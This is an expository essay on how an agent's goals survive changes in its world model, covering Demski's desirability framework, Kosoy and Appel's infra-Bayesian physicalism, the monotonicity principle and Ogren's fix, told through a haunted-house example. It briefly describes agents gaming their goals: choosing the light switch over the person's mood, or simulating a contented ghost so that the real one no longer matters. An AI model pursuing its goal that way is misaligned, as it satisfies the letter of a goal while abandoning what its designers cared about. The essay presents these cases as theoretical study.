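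An agent that averages the candidates' scores still spends its energy on acceleration. Using the smaller score instead removes that incentive. In the camera example, the same cautious rule would give the full score only if the light is on and the person is happy, so the agent couldn't satisfy it with the switch alone. But the rule depends on which candidates are included. If one is a variable that the agent can't affect and that always scores 0, the smallest score is always 0 and the agent becomes indifferent between all its actions.

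The agent can't use its old utility function to choose between the rules, because that function gives no scores to the states of the new model. Hibbard proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that judges changes to its utility function by its current one will keep the current one. The proof requires the current function to give a value to every history the agent considers, so it doesn't cover an agent whose goal refers to something missing from the new model. If the agent instead picks the interpretation under which it expects the highest score, the camera agent will choose the light over the person's mood, because it can control the light and may not be able to change the mood.

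The designer has to choose a rule for translating the goal before knowing what the better model will contain. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret what they value when their picture of the world changes.

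## Utilities without a fixed list of basic entities

Natural latents and De Blanc's maps carry a goal from one model to another. An agent wouldn't need either if its goal didn't depend on one model's list of what exists. Demski proposes giving up the utility function and attaching value to anything the agent can think about, whether ghosts, pipes or atoms. Kosoy and Appel keep the utility function but define it on computations, which can take place in any kind of physical world.

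### Utility as a function of worlds

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against a view that he calls reductive utility. It combines three claims:

- The possibilities that an agent considers are complete physical configurations of the universe, described in terms of some basic stuff such as quarks or strings.
- The agent's preferences are a function that gives each configuration a number.
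- A computer can calculate that number to any desired precision.

Demski knows of no written defense of the whole view and admits he may be attacking a straw man, but he expects that many people hold much of it.

On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, its utility function must detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. In the haunted house, the function would have to compute the ghost's mood from the positions of particles. The agent would also need a new function whenever its theory of physics changed. Demski prefers to start from the agent, which infers both tables and quarks from its experience. It can then have beliefs and preferences about either without defining one in terms of the other.

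The third claim excludes some simple goals. Suppose an agent gets utility 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write its history as a row of digits, with a 1 for the day it presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that calculates the utility to within 5 must stop after reading finitely many digits. If those digits are all zeros, the utility is 10 if a 1 comes later and −10 if none does. No answer is within 5 of both, so no such program exists. Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition also excludes such goals, but Demski doesn't want to rule them out, because some human preferences may be like this.

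### Desirability

His alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent has a collection of propositions that it can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Each has a probability $P$ and a desirability $U$, which is how good the agent expects things to be if the proposition is true. No proposition has to describe the world completely, and under Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms there is always more detail to add. The desirabilities only have to fit together. For any propositions $E$ and $A$,

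$$U(E) = \frac{U(E \wedge A)\,P(E \wedge A) + U(E \wedge \neg A)\,P(E \wedge \neg A)}{P(E)}$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". The desirability of a proposition is thus the average over its parts, weighted by their probabilities.

Take the first quiet night in the haunted house, before which the agent gave even odds that the ghost was content. The probability of a quiet night with a content ghost was 0.45, and with a discontented one 0.15. If these combinations have desirabilities of 100 and 0, a quiet night has a desirability of 0.45 × 100 / 0.6 = 75. Now the agent learns what a boiler is and divides the nights with a content ghost more finely:

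| Proposition | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet night, content ghost, boiler on | 0.30 | 90 |
| Quiet night, content ghost, boiler off | 0.15 | 120 |
| Quiet night, discontented ghost | 0.15 | 0 |

The first two rows average to 100, and all three average to (27 + 18) / 0.6 = 75. The agent has added a boiler to its world model without changing the desirability of a quiet night. It could add atoms in the same way, without ever needing to score a complete arrangement of them.

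The agent with the button can also choose using only expectations. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/4 to pressing on the first day, 1/8 to the second and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. Its expected utility starts at 0. After three days without pressing, the probability that it ever will is 1/9, and its expected utility is −7.8. These updates are easy to calculate, although no program can calculate the utility of every complete history. Pressing immediately has a utility of 10, so the agent does that.

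### When a proposition presupposes something false

An agent can keep its old goal as its model grows, as long as the new propositions subdivide the old ones. Subdividing helps less if an old proposition assumed something that turns out to be false.

Suppose the agent gives "the ghost is content" a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 100. The negation, "the ghost is not content", has a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of 0, and the agent has always taken it to mean that the ghost is discontented. Then the agent realizes that there may be no ghost. It divides the 0.25 into 0.05 for a discontented ghost and 0.20 for no ghost. The averaging formula allows it to continue in many ways, including these:

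| What keeps its old desirability of 0 | Discontented ghost | No ghost | "Not content" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the negation and a discontented ghost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the negation | −40 | 10 | 0 |
| Only a discontented ghost | 0 | 50 | 40 |

The axioms don't favor any of these rows, so the agent has to decide what it valued in the first place.

Ordinary learning doesn't settle this either. When an agent learns that a proposition $L$ is true, the new desirability of any proposition $X$ is the old desirability of "$X$ and $L$". But if every hypothesis in the agent's model has a ghost, "there is no ghost" has probability zero. The averaging formula would then divide by zero, so the old desirability of "$X$ and there is no ghost" is undefined.

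Errors in the model also affect the desirabilities. A quiet night has a desirability of 75 only because the agent thinks contented ghosts are quieter. A commenter on the essay asks whether it is safe for an agent to revise many desirabilities because it has corrected one probability.

Demski's answer relies on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The agent may change its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy for someone to make a sure profit by betting against them. In the discussion, he describes a market where traders buy and sell shares in propositions and in utility. If the utility shares never pay out, their price depends only on the traders' opinions, like the price of a collector's item, but trading still makes the prices more coherent over time. This sketch doesn't determine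 what a share should be worth if there is no ghost. Demski also notes that if delay has some benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while coherently believing that it will one day do so.

### Kosoy's criticism

In a review of Demski's essay, Kosoy agrees that the problem of ontology is real but thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker framework offers only a hint of a solution. A complete theory would explain what language the agent uses to form propositions and how observations change the desirability of those propositions. It would also include a proof that agents of this kind do well in some sense. She accepts that Demski may hope to get all this from logical induction, but says he hasn't shown that it works.

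She is also unconvinced that agents need goals like the one about the button. Such goals may have no best policy, and the expectations may be as hard to compute as the utility. In her example, someone picks a program at random, and the button is pressed on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. One can calculate the probability that the button is pressed within any finite number of days, but no algorithm can compute the probability that it is ever pressed, because that is the probability that a random program halts. Demski concedes that there may be no best policy and would aim for a limit on the agent's losses instead.

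In the discussion, Kosoy suggests stating the utility function in everyday terms and letting physics describe in more detail how everyday things behave. Someone who cares about people has a model of what a person is, with many adjustable parts, and anything that fits the model counts as a person. Demski doubts that one everyday vocabulary is enough. He gives the example of someone who draws values from both classical economics and a hippie worldview. The two outlooks are largely about different things, and working out how to combine them is a philosophical task that may never end. Kosoy replies that this is a fact about humans, whose preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and that a theory of ideal agents doesn't have to explain those changes.

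Her suggestion works well when the new model describes the things in the old one in more detail, as a model of atoms does for tables. But here the new model replaces the ghost with pipes rather than describing the ghost in more detail.

Another commenter objects that Jeffrey and Bolker's agent evaluates an action by how good it would be to learn that it had taken that action. If it usually burns incense when the ghost is upset, burning incense may count as bad news even though it calms the ghost. Demski accepts that the framework favors evaluating actions this way, but points out that a leading defender of causal decision theory, which evaluates actions only by their effects, also uses the framework.

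### Utility as a function of computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel address the ontological crisis that de Blanc described. If every hypothesis had to include a translation from its physical states into the terms of the goal, an agent that prefers simple hypotheses would take some absurd ones too seriously. For example, once a hypothesis contains a definition of paperclips, it takes little extra description to add that a constant of nature doubles if all paperclips are red.

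They instead treat value as a property of the computations that the physical world carries out. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines diamonds. For a selfish agent, they are runs of its own code on the experiences it wants to have. The theory uses credal sets and worst-case choices, as infra-Bayesian decision theory does, and scores outcomes by a loss, so lower numbers are better. The construction has five steps:

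1. Take a set of programs that includes the agent's own code. A "computational universe" assigns an output to every program in the set. In one such universe 7 × 9 is 63, and in another it is 42. The agent doesn't know all the true outputs.
2. Let each hypothesis have its own list of physical states, such as arrangements of furniture or of quantum fields. Add a credal set of joint distributions over these states and the computational universes.
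3. Work out which programs the physical world runs. It runs a program if the world would look different depending on the program's output. Kosoy and Appel call this step the bridge transform.
4. Discard the physical states. What remains is which programs run and what their outputs are. This has the same form under every hypothesis, so a single loss function applies to all of them.
5. For each policy, keep only the possibilities in which the agent's code follows that policy. Choose the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss, averaged over the hypotheses.

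To illustrate the third step, suppose the ghost's mind is a program that takes in the events of the evening and outputs either "knock" or "stay silent". Because of noise from the street, a microphone registers a knock on 70 percent of nights if the program outputs "knock" and on 10 percent if it outputs "stay silent". The two distributions overlap by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which is the highest possible probability that the world isn't running the program. The world therefore runs it with at least 60 percent probability. If the program gives the same output on ten nights, the overlap of the ten-night records shrinks to 0.023, and the lower limit rises to 97.7 percent. If pipes make the noise instead, the microphone registers a knock on 40 percent of nights whatever the program outputs. The overlap is then 1, so the recordings give no reason to think that a ghost's mind is running.

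The third step needs credal sets because the agent must leave open what a program outputs to compare the possible outputs. In the comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy explains that with a single probability distribution, almost all programs would always count as running.

The loss function depends on the physical world only through the computations that world runs. In a second AXRP interview with Filan, Kosoy accepts that this makes a simulation of a thing as valuable as the thing itself. The agent also can't want chairs if the universe obeys classical physics and sofas if it obeys quantum physics. Running the same program twice on the same input counts the same as running it once. Kosoy sees no clear way to count copies anyway, since a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors might be running one copy or two.

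### The monotonicity principle

Under this theory, an agent that assumes the worst can never benefit from preventing a computation, a consequence that many people find unacceptable. The bridge transform gives a lower limit on how likely the world is to run a program, but no upper limit below 1, because someone who looked at the world in finer detail might always find further computations in it. In the worst case, therefore, the computation runs even if the agent tries to prevent it.

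In effect, the agent replaces the loss of each situation with the largest loss among that situation and all those in which more is running. Suppose someone wants the ghost to have contented evenings, dislikes discontented ones, and regards a house without a ghost as halfway between. With invented numbers, and ignoring the programs' outputs, the losses change as follows:

| Evenings on which the ghost's mind runs | Loss the designer wrote | Loss the agent acts on |
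|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 |
| Contented only | 0 | 50 |
| Discontented only | 100 | 100 |
| Both kinds | 50 | 50 |

The agent now considers a house without a ghost as bad as a house with a miserable one. It also sees no harm in adding discontented evenings to contented ones. Kosoy and Appel call the restriction that running more computations can never increase the loss the monotonicity principle.

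As Kosoy explains in the comments, it follows that the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome and that creating a separate extra world can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death. But most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, and think it wrong to create people who will only suffer.

Kosoy and Appel list four possible responses, from the most plausible to the least:

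- Humans aren't perfect physicalists, so a theory of human preferences would need to add something to this one.
- The formalism contains a mistake.
- No agent can be certain that death is the end. Someone who prefers death to suffering may really be giving some probability to an afterlife.
- The principle is correct and people should accept its consequences.

In a review about a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the difficulty follows from making decisions by the worst case over credal sets, given some extra assumptions presented as reasonable, so it isn't specific to physicalism. The essay describes this as a significant flaw in infra-Bayesianism.

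Ogren (2025) removes the restriction in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* by changing the third step. A "conservative" bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which the least is running and adds only what is needed for a consistent hypothesis. If the pipes make all the noise and nothing in the house depends on the ghost's program, the agent can conclude that the program isn't running. It can then act on the losses the designer wrote. Ogren proves that the new transform always produces a valid hypothesis about computations, and that applying it to such a hypothesis changes nothing.

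Kosoy and Appel had mentioned a similar change as an easy way to escape monotonicity. In their original theory, a finer description of the world only narrows down what the agent already considered possible, but in the conservative version, an agent may be sure that no ghost's mind is running and then find one in the finer description. They warned that this would likely damage the agent's ability to learn. Neither of Ogren's two results restores the lost property. The original theory also has gaps here, because Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved that their agents learn to do well, and they worked mainly with finite sets.

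### The ghost under both proposals

When the plumber makes his offer, Jeffrey and Bolker's agent averages over houses with and without a ghost, so it accepts at the same probabilities as an agent whose utility function has a default value for a ghostless house. But Jeffrey and Bolker's agent can judge what a ghostless house is worth when the question comes up, so nobody has to write that value into a function beforehand. The framework doesn't determine what the value should be.

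For Kosoy and Appel's agent, a goal about a ghost still has meaning in a house with only pipes, because the ghost's mind is a program that the world either runs or doesn't. But the designer must have written that program. People who believe in ghosts don't have a description that precise, and there is no real ghost to copy it from.

If the agent has such a program and a computer, it can simulate a contented evening itself. With the losses in the table, this lowers the loss in a ghostless house from 100 to 50. It does the same in a house with a miserable ghost, and from then on the agent doesn't care how the real ghost feels, so it accepts the plumber's offer because of the heating costs. Under the conservative transform, the agent would still have a reason to run the simulation, but it would also care about a real ghost's discontented evenings, because the loss is 50 with both kinds of evening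 and 0 with only contented ones.

The exorcist case is a harder test. If the ghost is miserable and nothing can cheer it up, the agent in the original theory has no reason to send it away, since an empty house is as bad as a haunted one. Under the conservative transform, the agent hires the exorcist and reduces the loss from 100 to 50, but only because the designer set the loss for a house without a ghost at 50. Jeffrey and Bolker's agent hires the exorcist if it finds an empty house more desirable than a miserable ghost, and their axioms allow it to prefer either.
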